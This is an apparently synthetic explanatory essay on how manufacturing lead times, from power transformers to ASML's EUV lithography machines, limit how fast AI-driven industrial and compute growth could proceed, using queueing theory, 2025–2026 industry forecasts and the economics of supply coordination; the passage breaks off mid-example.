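# Supply Chain Lead Times and the Speed of AI-Driven Industrial Growth

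## What lead times are and where the time goes

In manufacturing and construction, the *lead time* of a product is the time from placing an order to receiving the goods. It may be a day for a box of screws and several years for a gas turbine. Lead times occur at every stage of production, since the firm that makes the turbine has to order forgings and bearings, which have lead times of their own. They matter to the study of artificial intelligence because some forecasts have AI systems running industry as well as writing software. How fast physical output could grow depends partly on which parts of a lead time superhuman planning would shorten.

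Much of that debate concerns *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the economy. Writers call a takeoff slow or fast depending on its length. They often measure growth by the *doubling time*, which is how long output, or the stock of machines, takes to double. An economy that grows 3% a year has a doubling time of about 23 years. At that rate, a long lead time is mostly a nuisance, because a buyer who must order two and a half years ahead has to plan for needs about 8% larger than today's. With a doubling time of one year, the same buyer has to plan for needs 5.7 times as large. If the lead time then fell to three months, the buyer would have to allow for only 19% growth.

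A lead time consists of *process time*, when people and machines are making, testing or moving the goods, and *queue time*, when the order is waiting for capacity. Better planning alone does little to shorten process time, because steps such as cooling steel take the same time however well they are planned. Whether it could shorten queue time is less clear and depends on why the queue exists.

### A transformer order, taken apart

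Large power transformers are a good test case because they are scarce and official studies describe their manufacture in detail. Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again for use. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), a large unit weighs between 100 and 400 tons and costs millions of dollars. Each customer orders to its own specification, so makers build only about 1.3 units per design.

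Making and delivering a transformer takes seven steps. Engineers design the unit. Workers stack sheets of special electrical steel into a core, then wind insulated copper conductors and fit them around it. They dry the core and windings because moisture weakens the insulation. Meanwhile, other workers build the steel tank, which must be ready before drying ends or the parts will start to reabsorb moisture. Final assembly requires a very clean space, and testing follows. Crews then drain the oil, remove the radiators and the bushings (the parts that connect the transformer to the power line), and ship the unit, often on a special type of railcar. North America has about 30 of these railcars. A better schedule might overlap more of the steps, though work on the tank and the core already overlaps.

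The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) puts the average lead time for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks after receipt of order. That was ten weeks shorter than in the previous quarter, according to *Mind the gap*, by the firm's analysts Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske. The 128 weeks are counted from the order, so they leave out bidding and the buyer's vetting of manufacturers, which the Department of Energy says can take several years.

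The time needed to make one is less certain. Modellers of very fast growth, who want only the fabrication cycle, use about three months, or 13 weeks. By that estimate, 115 of the 128 weeks, or about 90% of the wait, go to something other than fabrication. But the Department of Energy puts manufacture at more than six months, which lowers the non-fabrication share to 80% at most.

We can also avoid the question of what counts as manufacturing by looking at the total time from order to delivery where the queue is short. In 2010, American manufacturers delivered five to 12 months after the order on average, according to the Department of Energy. A comparison across regions gives a similar answer. In *24+ Month Lead Times*, Fayyaz (2026), an analyst at the market research firm PTR, finds that large units take around 12 months in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with as much as 60 months in North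 America and Europe.

| Yardstick for making a transformer | Weeks | Share of a 128-week wait left over |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication cycle alone | 13 | 90% |
| Manufacture, U.S. Department of Energy | more than 26 | less than 80% |
| Order to delivery, US makers, 2010 | 22 to 52 | 59% to 83% |
| Order to delivery, Asia-Pacific, Fayyaz | about 52 | 59% |

So nine tenths is the top of the range, and six tenths looks like a reasonable floor, since a 12-month delivery surely includes some queueing too. The comparison is rough because Wood Mackenzie sorts lead times by type of transformer, not voltage, so its average mixes sizes, while the Department of Energy describes only units rated at 100 megavolt-amperes or more.

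Before the pandemic, transformer lead times ran from 30 to 60 weeks, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate in POWER Magazine, with much of the spread due to size and regular orders for a proven design. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that the average then rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024. The time needed to wind copper did not more than double in those three years, so the work itself is unlikely to explain the increase.

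### How a backlog turns into a wait

The length of such a wait follows from Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. In a steady system, the average number of items in the system equals the rate at which items pass through multiplied by the average time each one spends there, so the wait is the backlog divided by the output rate.

A plant that delivers 100 transformers a year and has 250 on order will take 250/100 = 2.5 years, or 130 weeks, to fill a new order, which is close to the real average. If each unit takes three months to make, then by the same law the plant has 100 × 0.25 = 25 units in production, and work on the other 225 has not started.

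If a transformer plant has 250 orders in its queue and delivers 100 units a year, a new customer waits 2.5 years. Cutting that wait to one year requires removing 150 orders or raising output to 250 units a year. Reordering the queue does neither, though it can put a hospital's transformer ahead of a warehouse's, which may be well worth doing even though the warehouse then waits longer. Making each unit in half the time also leaves the new customer's wait at 2.5 years, unless the faster work frees floor space that the plant uses to deliver more units a year. Getting more output from the same building is probably the main way that better planning inside a factory could shorten a long queue.

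The same law gives the size of a buyer's *pipeline inventory*, the goods it has ordered but not yet received. A utility that installs ten transformers a year needs about 25 on order when the lead time is 128 weeks, and about six when it is 30 weeks. When lead times lengthen, buyers therefore have to place a burst of extra orders to keep the same supply coming, even if electricity use has not risen. Such bursts contribute to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass upstream from the final customer.

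### Why busy plants have queues, and when that matters

Some orders have to wait even when a plant has enough capacity. The wait climbs steeply as *utilisation*, the share of the plant's capacity in use, nears 100%. The simplest model has one machine, orders that arrive at random moments, and jobs of random length. In this model, *s* is the average job time, *u* is utilisation and *W* is the average wait before a job starts.

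A newcomer finds some number of orders ahead of it, and each takes *s* on average to clear (under the kind of randomness the model assumes, a half-finished job has as long left, on average, as a fresh one). Little's law gives that number as the arrival rate times the total time an order spends in the system, *W* + *s*. And the arrival rate times *s* is simply *u*. So *W* = *u*(*W* + *s*), which rearranges to

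*W* = *s* × *u*/(1 − *u*).

At 80% utilisation, the average wait is 4 times the job time. It rises to 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. This happens because the machine stands idle when orders happen to thin out, and those lost hours cannot be recovered when orders bunch up again.

A superhuman planner could shorten this queue because randomness causes it. In a standard approximation by the mathematician John Kingman, the wait is proportional both to the variability of arrivals and job times and to *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is utilisation. If orders came at even intervals and every job took the same time, no order would wait, even at 99% utilisation. Better forecasts, steadier ordering and fewer breakdowns all make arrivals and job times less variable.

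However, I doubt that random bunching explains much of the 128-week transformer wait. Real plants work on many units at once, which smooths out the bunching. If the example plant has 25 building positions that each take three months per unit, the formula for parallel machines gives an average wait of less than three weeks at 90% utilisation. The wait can rise more steeply with utilisation at a single shared station, such as a test bay, but jobs there take days, not months.

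When a plant is overloaded, meaning that orders arrive faster than it can fill them, the queue grows until somebody adds capacity or customers give up. The formula no longer applies, because utilisation would have to exceed 100%. If the example plant receives 120 orders a year and delivers 100, its backlog grows by 20 orders a year, which adds about ten weeks to the wait each year. The real average wait rose by some 23 weeks a year between 2021 and 2024. If output had stayed flat, orders must have run about 45% ahead of deliveries for those three years. This estimate is crude because output did not stay exactly flat, but Wood Mackenzie's figures make an overload of roughly that size believable, since they show that American demand for power transformers more than doubled between 2019 and 2025.

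Fayyaz reports that factories for large transformers run at only about 70% of capacity on average worldwide, which should mean short queues nearly everywhere and is hard to reconcile with long lead times. Geography is surely part of the explanation. A world average can combine spare capacity in some places with full order books in others, and Fayyaz notes that strong demand in China and India limits what Asian plants can offer to buyers elsewhere. The other likely part is that some plants have empty building positions but lack the steel, trained winders or particular component needed to use them. If so, existing factories could supply some of the missing output, but the shortages would have to be solved outside the transformer plants.

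### How one queue leads to another

Supply chains have levels, or *tiers*: a product's maker buys from tier 1, which buys from tier 2, and so on. For a transformer, tier 1 includes the suppliers of electrical steel, copper wire, bushings and tap changers (devices that adjust the voltage ratio while the unit is running). According to Fayyaz, bushings and tap changers are the parts that most often delay a build, because few suppliers are qualified to make them. A transformer can't be finished without its bushings, even if every other part is ready.

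Bushings show how this limits what a planner can gain at any one tier. In 2014 the Department of Energy wrote of bushing lead times of up to five months. By September 2026 they had reached two years, as reported by Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*. Suppose a transformer maker orders its bushings on the day it signs the contract. They arrive after about 104 weeks, and only then can the maker finish and test the unit. Clearing the maker's own queue entirely would therefore save at most 24 of the 128 weeks. Keeping bushings in stock would help, but makers usually customise them for each transformer, so a stock of the right ones is hard to hold. (Standard designs would change this, and they are a matter of agreement between buyers and makers, not of physics.)

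Waits at two tiers can overlap, as these do, but they add up when shortening a queue requires building something. A queue caused by overload shrinks only when output rises, and once a plant has raised output as far as it can on its existing floor, it needs new buildings and machines from suppliers that have lead times too. The chief executive of Hitachi Energy, a large transformer maker, told S&P Global that expanding was not easy "because the machines have a lead time". Transformers Magazine's *Transformer Shortage Fuels Grid Investment* (2026) puts the time to procure specialised factory equipment at two to four years. New production lines for electrical steel also take years to commission, according to Fayyaz, and the United States has only one domestic producer.

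The *construction lag* is the time between committing resources to a building or machine and its first output. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer factory in Virginia in September 2025 and expects it to start operating in the second half of 2028 (Behr 2025, *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory*). That is about three years, longer than the 128-week wait for a transformer. A firm that decides to build a factory because of the order backlog will therefore open it after those orders were due for delivery.

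Better foresight could have prevented much of this. A manufacturer that knew in 2019 what demand would be in 2025 could have built the factory in time, and superhuman planning ought to improve forecasting. But manufacturers also have to trust a forecast enough to pay for new capacity. The transformer industry has been through booms and busts, and NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council of executives that advises the US president, describes makers as wary of adding capacity even after it became clear that this shortage was not an ordinary cycle. The council wants better demand forecasts for the next 10 to 15 years and long-term contracts that commit customers to buying. Forecasts cannot clear an existing backlog, so the choice is then between getting more out of existing plants and waiting for new ones.

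People who study AI and industry disagree about how much delays like these will limit growth. Some argue that lead times will keep growth slow however good the planning, because every new factory needs machines that other factories must make first. Others argue that most of the delay is waiting and poor coordination, which good enough planning would remove. Still others calculate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year even with production and construction delays.

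## The case that lead times keep growth slow

The argument starts from the fact that a plant making twice as many transformers needs twice as much electrical steel, twice as much copper and twice as many bushings, unless somebody redesigns the transformer. The steel mill then needs more ore, furnaces and power, and the furnace maker needs more from its own suppliers. Suppose that nine of a product's ten inputs double every year and the tenth grows by 10%. Output can grow faster than 10% a year while stocks and spare capacity of the tenth input last. After that, output grows 10% a year and takes just over seven years to double, and better planning of the other nine inputs doesn't help.

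Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) argues that supply chains and planning would slow the growth described by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote of robot factories building more robot factories until they cover the Nevada desert. By its reasoning, robots would have to mine and haul the materials for those factories, and the factories would have to build those robots. Nobody can ramp up one high-end product without ramping up everything that goes into it. Plans and permits add more delay because "everything that needs to be done by people is very slow". CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next collider. The essay concludes that the robot revolution will take decades at best.

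The circular dependency between robots and mines is less of an obstacle than it looks. Steelmakers already build their mills out of steel, and the economy still grows. Estimating how fast such a loop could run is a task for growth models that include delays. The CERN example is also weak evidence about a world with very capable AI, since drafting plans is the kind of work AI would speed up most.

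AI's boom may be a poor guide to how fast the rest of industry can grow. A small industry can grow very quickly by taking inputs from larger ones, as AI companies have taken chip-making capacity from phones and PCs. The whole economy cannot double this way, because there are no other industries to take inputs from.

### Bigger projects take longer

In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to the AI industry itself. It expected slower growth in compute, the computing power that AI companies own or rent. Nobody knows how well a much larger stock of chips will pay, so investors would rather expand it about tenfold at a time and see the returns before they fund the next expansion. Larger expansions also require larger projects, which have longer lead times.

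| What an AI company needs | Compute investment | Epoch AI's estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| To rent processors | under $30 million | about 0 |
| To buy processors | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
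| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

According to Epoch, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. This is consistent with the two ends of the table, where lead time rises by about four and a half years over four tenfold increases, from $30 million to $300 billion. But most of the increase comes at larger scales. Going from $30 million to $1 billion adds six months, while going from upgrading a chip factory to building one adds two or three years.

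How much this slows growth depends on whether investors wait for each expansion to arrive before ordering the next, and on how large each expansion is. If they wait, and each expansion is tenfold and takes *T* years, compute grows by a factor of 10^(1/*T*) a year. Epoch put OpenAI's trend at about 2.2 times a year, which waiting would slow only if *T* exceeded 2.9 years. At four and a half years, growth would fall to 1.7 times a year, which is still a doubling every 16 months. If more cautious investors only doubled compute at each step, the same lead time would give a doubling time of four and a half years.

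On the old trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030. Epoch's adjustment for lead times moved that to around 2035. Epoch's headline estimate of one extra year per tenfold increase explains less than two years of that delay, because its starting point of about $15 billion is less than two tenfold increases below a trillion. The rest comes from letting the waits accumulate from step to step, which happens only if companies finish one step before starting the next. Epoch judged that "lead times cannot be sufficiently reduced to prevent a slowdown", but it allowed that a tenfold increase might add only four months.

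### What buyers did in 2026

The largest buyers paid well ahead of delivery. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel says that Google's $180 billion of capital spending for 2026 includes deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029 and construction of data centres for 2027. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centres, and is not the Patel who reported on bushings. For a buyer who pays this far ahead, a long lead time delays the first delivery but need not slow the growth that follows, because the orders for successive years overlap.

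OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023, in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

OpenAI's data centre capacity, measured by the power it draws, also supports Epoch's forecast. Capacity was 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow about 2.5 times a year, down from three times a year between 2023 and 2025. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* reports a company memo with a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030, which would mean growth of only 1.4 times a year from 2027. Over the five years from 2025, growth would average 1.7 times a year, well below the 2.2 that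 Epoch started from.

Epoch was wrong that compute spending would slow soon, but it may still be right about the rest of the decade. The test is imperfect because companies had probably ordered much of the equipment that arrived in 2026 before Epoch published its forecast, and because firms often raise their plans for distant years as those years approach.

Some companies were as cautious as Epoch expected. According to Patel, Anthropic signed fewer compute contracts than it could have because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue fell short. Its revenue then jumped, and it had to turn to lower-quality providers and pay more for capacity at short notice.

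Physical delays also occurred, though their scale is disputed. Futurism repeats a claim that about half the data centres due to open in the United States face delay or cancellation, largely because of a shortage of electrical components. SemiAnalysis calls this an inflated version of an April 2026 Bloomberg article. SemiAnalysis is Patel's own firm, so it is not an independent check on him, but Patel himself mentions delays at Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

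### The lithography ceiling

Patel thinks power and data centres are the quick part of the supply chain. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, whereas a chip factory takes two to three years. Every leading-edge chip factory depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million.

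Patel works out how many EUV machines it takes to supply a gigawatt of AI chips each year. For Nvidia's Rubin chips, a gigawatt requires about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it performs

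75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, and Patel uses 3.5.

Patel estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027, and only a little over 100 a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else. Patel says they will also be used for other things, so the real limit is lower.

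Two hundred gigawatts is about ten times the total data centre capacity that America is adding in 2026, which Patel puts at roughly 20 gigawatts. But the supply of machines limits growth. Going from about 275 machines at the start of 2026 to 700 at the end of 2030 is growth of 21% a year, or a doubling time of 3.7 years. AI chip production can grow faster than that only by using the machines better or by taking them from other products.

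It is unclear how much more chipmaking capacity AI can take from other products. Patel thinks the shift from phones and PCs is nearly complete, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC, which makes its processors, and SK Hynix, which makes memory. The energy data firm Enverus estimates that AI took only 20% to 25% of EUV passes in 2025 and will take about 30% by 2030. If so, AI could still take much more, at the expense of phone buyers. But Enverus also forecasts only 25 gigawatts of AI chip production in 2030. That looks too low next to Patel's figure of 20 gigawatts of new American data centre capacity in 2026, even allowing for the power that data centres use for other equipment.

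ASML's plans already exceed part of Patel's forecast. In July 2026, ASML (2026) expected to have capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines that year, slightly fewer than Patel's 70. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript, gives these capacities as about 85 machines and then 110. The second increase would take ASML past Patel's figure for the end of the decade two years early. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts the company could do this in its existing clean rooms.

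By October, Fouquet was saying that even ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to expand further, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September.

Putting ASML's numbers into Patel's calculation gives the ceilings below. Each starts from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026 and assumes that none retire and all are used for AI.

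| Assumption about ASML's output | Machines by end of 2030 | Ceiling, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 700 | 200 |
| ASML's plan to 2028, then flat at 110 a year | 755 | 215 |
| 30% growth every year to 2030 | 865 | 245 |
| The same, with machines from 2027 about 12% faster | 865 | 265 |

The last row is based on a remark by ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that 30% more machines in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity, because the newer models work faster. In the third row, ASML's annual output nearly triples by 2030, but the ceiling rises by less than a quarter, because the existing stock of machines is so large that even fast growth in new ones changes the total slowly. This is perhaps the best evidence for the view that lead times will hold growth back, and it does not depend on ASML being cautious about expanding.

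Some forecasters who took fast AI progress seriously have lowered their forecasts because of lead times. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the world would have 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on that estimate but expects slower growth, mainly because of EUV lithography.

### What faster office work would leave

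If AI could do all the office work in the chip industry at ten times human speed, it would design factories, schedule construction, manage logistics and find the causes of defects. It could also write better training courses for technicians, but much of the work on an EUV machine would remain.

ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the machine's light source in San Diego. It drops beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser, which makes the tin give off ultraviolet light. The German firm Zeiss makes the optics, about 18 mirrors per machine by Patel's count, each coated with many extremely thin layers. A flaw in one layer can spoil the mirror. Two moving stages, one for the wafer and one for the stencil of the circuit, have to stay aligned to within about a nanometre while accelerating hard in opposite directions. ASML assembles and tests all this in the Netherlands, takes it apart,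 flies it to the customer and puts it together again. This takes many months, and Patel says there is no quick way to increase production.

Chip factories have a similar problem. When a factory starts making a new kind of chip, its engineers run wafers through thousands of steps, look for defects, change the settings and run more wafers. AI could analyse each round almost instantly. But a wafer can take months to go through all the steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 that no simulation predicts. Even the concrete in a new building takes about a month to reach full strength.

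Robots might help less than expected, because the most advanced factories already move and process wafers automatically, and people mostly repair and maintain the equipment. Technicians are scarce, but training them takes between a few weeks and two years, far less time than it would take to design and prove a robot that does the job better. Fitting the wrong seal to a $300 million machine is also an expensive mistake, so factories would want months of trials before using robots for this work.

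One guess from inside the chip industry is that AI of this kind, even with capable robots, would raise growth in leading-edge capacity from 14% a year to 17% or 18%, cutting the doubling time from about 5.3 years to a little over four. The 14% baseline looks too low, because ASML's plan would enlarge the stock of EUV machines by about 25% in 2027 without superhuman planning. The comparison is loose, since lithography capacity isn't the same as chip capacity. A fair test of the guess would be whether AI could help ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans to make 110 in 2028 and has said nothing to suggest that 200 is close.

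None of this limits progress in algorithms, which AI companies can improve without a single new factory.

### Ways around the slowest tier

The rule that every tier must double holds only while each unit of output needs the same inputs. Patel's figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt applies to one generation of chips and doesn't account for how much computing a gigawatt provides. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with 1.65 coming from making more chips and 1.35 from making better ones. Four more years of improvement at 1.35 would yield 3.3 times as much computing from the same number of chips. Some of that gain would require more lithography, though, since newer processes tend to need more EUV passes per wafer.

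Another workaround is to return to older processes. The host of Patel's interview asks why chipmakers could not go back to 7-nanometre chips, which Chinese firms make with older lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times. The host estimates that this might add 50 to 100 gigawatts. Patel agrees that it could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but he thinks old chips are less useful than their raw speed suggests. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and data move tens or hundreds of times more slowly between chips than within one, which favours denser chips.

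Patel's own example also suggests that chips can improve greatly without advances in lithography. Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform the previous Hopper generation by about 20 times when running certain large models at a set speed, and Patel says both come from the same process generation. Blackwell uses more silicon per chip, which accounts for some of the gap, but most of it must come from better design and faster networking. Patel says designers could carry only some of these improvements back to 7 nanometres. Still, a planner with superhuman engineering skill would presumably try to improve design and networking before waiting for ASML.

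Chipmakers can also get more from their existing machines by buying upgrades from ASML that raise the output of older models. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, puts upgrade sales at €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though ASML's own category for these sales also includes servicing. Patel leaves these gains out of his calculation for simplicity.

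New methods are slower to help. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel now uses the next type of EUV machine, which prints finer detail in one exposure, for some layers of a commercial processor. But ASML makes that machine too, so it depends on much the same suppliers. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns without EUV optics, but chipmakers don't use them for mass production because they are extremely slow. An economy that cared more about expanding quickly than about cost might build warehouses full of them. Nobody has shown that this would be quicker than making more EUV machines.

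Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least for long. The 3.5 EUV machines behind a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre and its chips cost about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices to pay for expansion, the cost of a gigawatt would rise by little more than 2%, and by less once the machines had been used for several years. Patel says ASML and Zeiss never tried to expand on the scale needed because they had lived through booms and busts and did not expect AI demand to grow so large. ASML's rapid change of plan in 2026 supports him. The company was also preparing for 110 machines before it had the orders. Dassen said, "we're not waiting, we're preempting."

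Skilled labour is harder to buy. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss work on these optics, and their skills take years to acquire. Sceptics see this as a reason to expect slow growth. Their assumption that such specialists can't be trained quickly is also the one most likely to fail if machines learn to do skilled manual work, because once one robot has a skill, it can be copied to others as software.

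Physical process time would remain, but it would delay growth in output without capping it. If a set of mirrors took a year to make, then by Little's law Zeiss would deliver 65 sets a year with 65 in progress, and 650 a year with 650 in progress. Better planning could not shorten the year's wait for the first extra set. After that, output would depend on how many sets Zeiss could work on at once, and so on how quickly it could build the workshops and equipment to make them.

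## The case that better coordination removes most of the delay

If Zeiss had known in 2020 how many EUV mirrors the AI industry would want, it might have had the workshops ready. Some writers think much industrial delay comes from similar failures to plan ahead. They argue that the world already has the workers, machines and materials to make far more than it does, but lacks the planning to use them well and start each expansion on time. AI could supply that planning cheaply and in very large amounts.

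### What AI might get out of today's workers and firms

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think AI might raise physical output about tenfold by directing manual workers, before robots replace them. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them in real time. It would also use the data to improve how whole factories run. On a large project, AI could track everyone's work and change the plan as things went wrong.

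| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | about 2 | Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average; US labourers earn from $13 to $26 an hour |
| Better-run firms | about 3 | Three papers on how much productivity varies between firms |
| More workers | about 2 | A guess about office workers moving into manual jobs |

The figure for workers comes from two studies of output, at least one of which covered mostly manual jobs. In one, a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times as much, and only about one worker in 700 would do better. The other study implies 1.9 times for a worker at that level. The estimate for firms uses only two standard deviations, because AI without good robots would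 be slow to improve old equipment, and it gives a gain of 1.7 to 3.7 times.

They put the combined gap between average and best workers and firms at roughly 2 to 6 times. They then round up, because AI might direct people better than any manager does today, and because office workers whose jobs AI had taken could do manual work, which "could easily be another 2X". The product of the three multipliers is 12, which they report as about 10. They call the note rough and say they are less confident in it than usual.

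The doubling of the workforce is the weakest of the three. It requires about as many people willing to take up manual work as already do it, which may be true of a rich country but isn't true of the world. Multiplying the gains from workers and firms also counts some gains twice, since the best firms presumably employ many of the best workers. However, the bell curve may understate how good the very best workers are.

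Machines are the bigger difficulty for lead times, though. More workers, each producing more, can raise output tenfold only if machines and materials keep up. Transformer plants running at 70% of capacity could deliver at most 1.4 times as much at full capacity, and EUV machines that already run 90% of the time could produce at most 1.1 times as much by running constantly. AI could also increase output per machine hour, such as by cutting defects, but probably not tenfold. The estimate seems most believable for work that depends mainly on people, such as construction, repairs and winding transformer coils.

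The gain from better coordination also happens only once. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, or growth of 26% a year over ten years and 58% a year over five. After that, the economy needs new machines to keep growing that fast. Forethought makes a similar point, because humans can only work so efficiently.

### How a shared plan shortens a chain

How soon new machines arrive depends partly on when each firm decides to expand. Suppose a manufacturer buys components from a component plant, which buys processed material from a materials plant, which is supplied by a mine. All four are at full capacity when demand for the manufacturer's product doubles. The manufacturer needs 6 months to double its capacity, the component plant 12, the materials plant 18 and the mine 24.

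Suppose each tier expands only when larger orders reach it. The maker is ready in month 6 and starts ordering twice as many components. The component plant then expands and is ready in month 18. It waits until then to order more material, and so on up the chain, until the mine opens its extension in month 60. If all four firms instead work from a shared plan and start on the first day, the chain is ready in month 24, even though each expansion takes just as long as before.

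| Tier | Months to expand | Ready if it waits for orders | Ready if all start at once | Latest start to be ready by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product maker | 6 | month 6 | month 6 | month 18 |
| Component plant | 12 | month 18 | month 12 | month 12 |
| Materials plant | 18 | month 36 | month 18 | month 6 |
| Mine | 24 | month 60 | month 24 | month 0 |

A careful planner would stagger the four starts. The product maker can wait until month 18, which saves it from paying for an idle plant and gives it another year and a half of sales figures before it commits. The mine has to start right away, without those figures.

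Coordination cannot shorten the total time if each tier needs its supplier's new output before it can build. If builders cannot start on the materials plant until the extended mine delivers, cannot start on the component plant until the materials plant delivers, and so on, the times add up to 60 months. Real chains are usually a mixture of steps that must wait and steps that can overlap. If only the materials plant has to wait for the mine, the whole chain takes 24 + 18 = 42 months, and the other two expansions fit inside that. A project cannot finish sooner than its longest run of steps that must follow one another, which project managers call the critical path.

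Strict dependence of this sort is rarer than it sounds. Steel mills are made of steel, but existing mills produce enough in a year to build many new ones, so a planner would only have to give the new mill's girders priority. The problem becomes serious when the economy grows so fast that new plants need more of a product than existing plants can spare. That might well happen for some products in an economy that doubled every year.

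### Other ways to cut the wait

Buyers can order the slowest items early, as Google has done with gas turbines. That takes foresight and money more than intelligence, but a large project has many thousands of parts, and an AI planner might be less likely than a human to overlook a valve with a two-year lead time.

Pooling stock also helps. Suppose 25 utilities each keep two spare transformers, 50 in all. If failures at different utilities are independent, the variation in total failures grows only with the square root of the number of utilities, so a shared pool of 10 spares can give the same protection. That frees 40 transformers at once, almost five months' output from a plant that makes 100 a year. But most large transformers are custom-built, so pooling needs standard designs first.

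Redesign could matter more. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that engineering effort, rather than the supply of robots, limits how fast automation can spread. In its example, a manufacturing job takes 1,000 motions, and a line of 1,000 simple devices, each doing one motion, can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much per dollar. Those ratios are illustrative, but they explain why mass producers use so few humanoid machines. The essay predicts that AI will take over much of the work of designing the devices and their parts.

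The essay gives one example, a Chinese company that wanted to sell a chess-playing robot. The arm that moves the pieces would have pushed the price to around $40,000, and the company told the BBC that using AI in the engineering had cut this to $1,000. The claim comes from the company itself and concerns cost rather than lead time. Still, the example is relevant because a transformer maker short of bushings would also like to replace one difficult component.

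Finally, a planner can move capacity to where it is worth most. Markets already do much of this. When contracts for older AI chips expire, the highest bidder gets the capacity, and Patel has seen AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for an Nvidia H100 that costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run. But prices cannot move capacity that is under contract, and the cloud company CoreWeave has more than 98% of its compute under contracts of more than three years.

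### Why suppliers don't trust forecasts

Firms start together less often than the time savings would suggest. Chipmakers have tried it, and *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) examines a large chipmaker and one of its equipment suppliers around 2000. Each quarter, the chipmaker used a shared online system to send forecasts of the machines it would want over the next seven quarters. The supplier typically needed three to five months to make a machine, but customers wanted delivery within three, so it had to start before receiving a firm order.

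Both firms could see the chipmaker's order forecasts, but the supplier largely ignored them. Of 143 forecast orders, the chipmaker cancelled 43 and changed the delivery dates of another 76. Cohen and colleagues inferred how the supplier weighed its risks from when it started work. Compared with a late order, it behaved as if a cancelled order cost about twice as much and holding a finished machine too long cost about three times as much.

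A manufacturer that faces no penalty for overstating its forecast gains by doing so, because the supplier then builds more capacity. The supplier knows this and discounts the forecast, which leaves both worse off than if they had shared the true forecast. *Contracting to Assure Supply* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2001) sets out this problem formally.

The conflict is easy to calculate from the prices in an experiment by Özer, Zheng and Chen. A supplier pays 60 for each unit of capacity and sells each unit it makes to a manufacturer for 75. The manufacturer resells it for 100. Demand equals the manufacturer's private forecast, which is between 100 and 400, plus or minus a random amount of up to 75.

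- The manufacturer makes 25 on every sale and pays nothing for idle capacity, so it wants enough for the highest possible demand, which is 75 units above its forecast.
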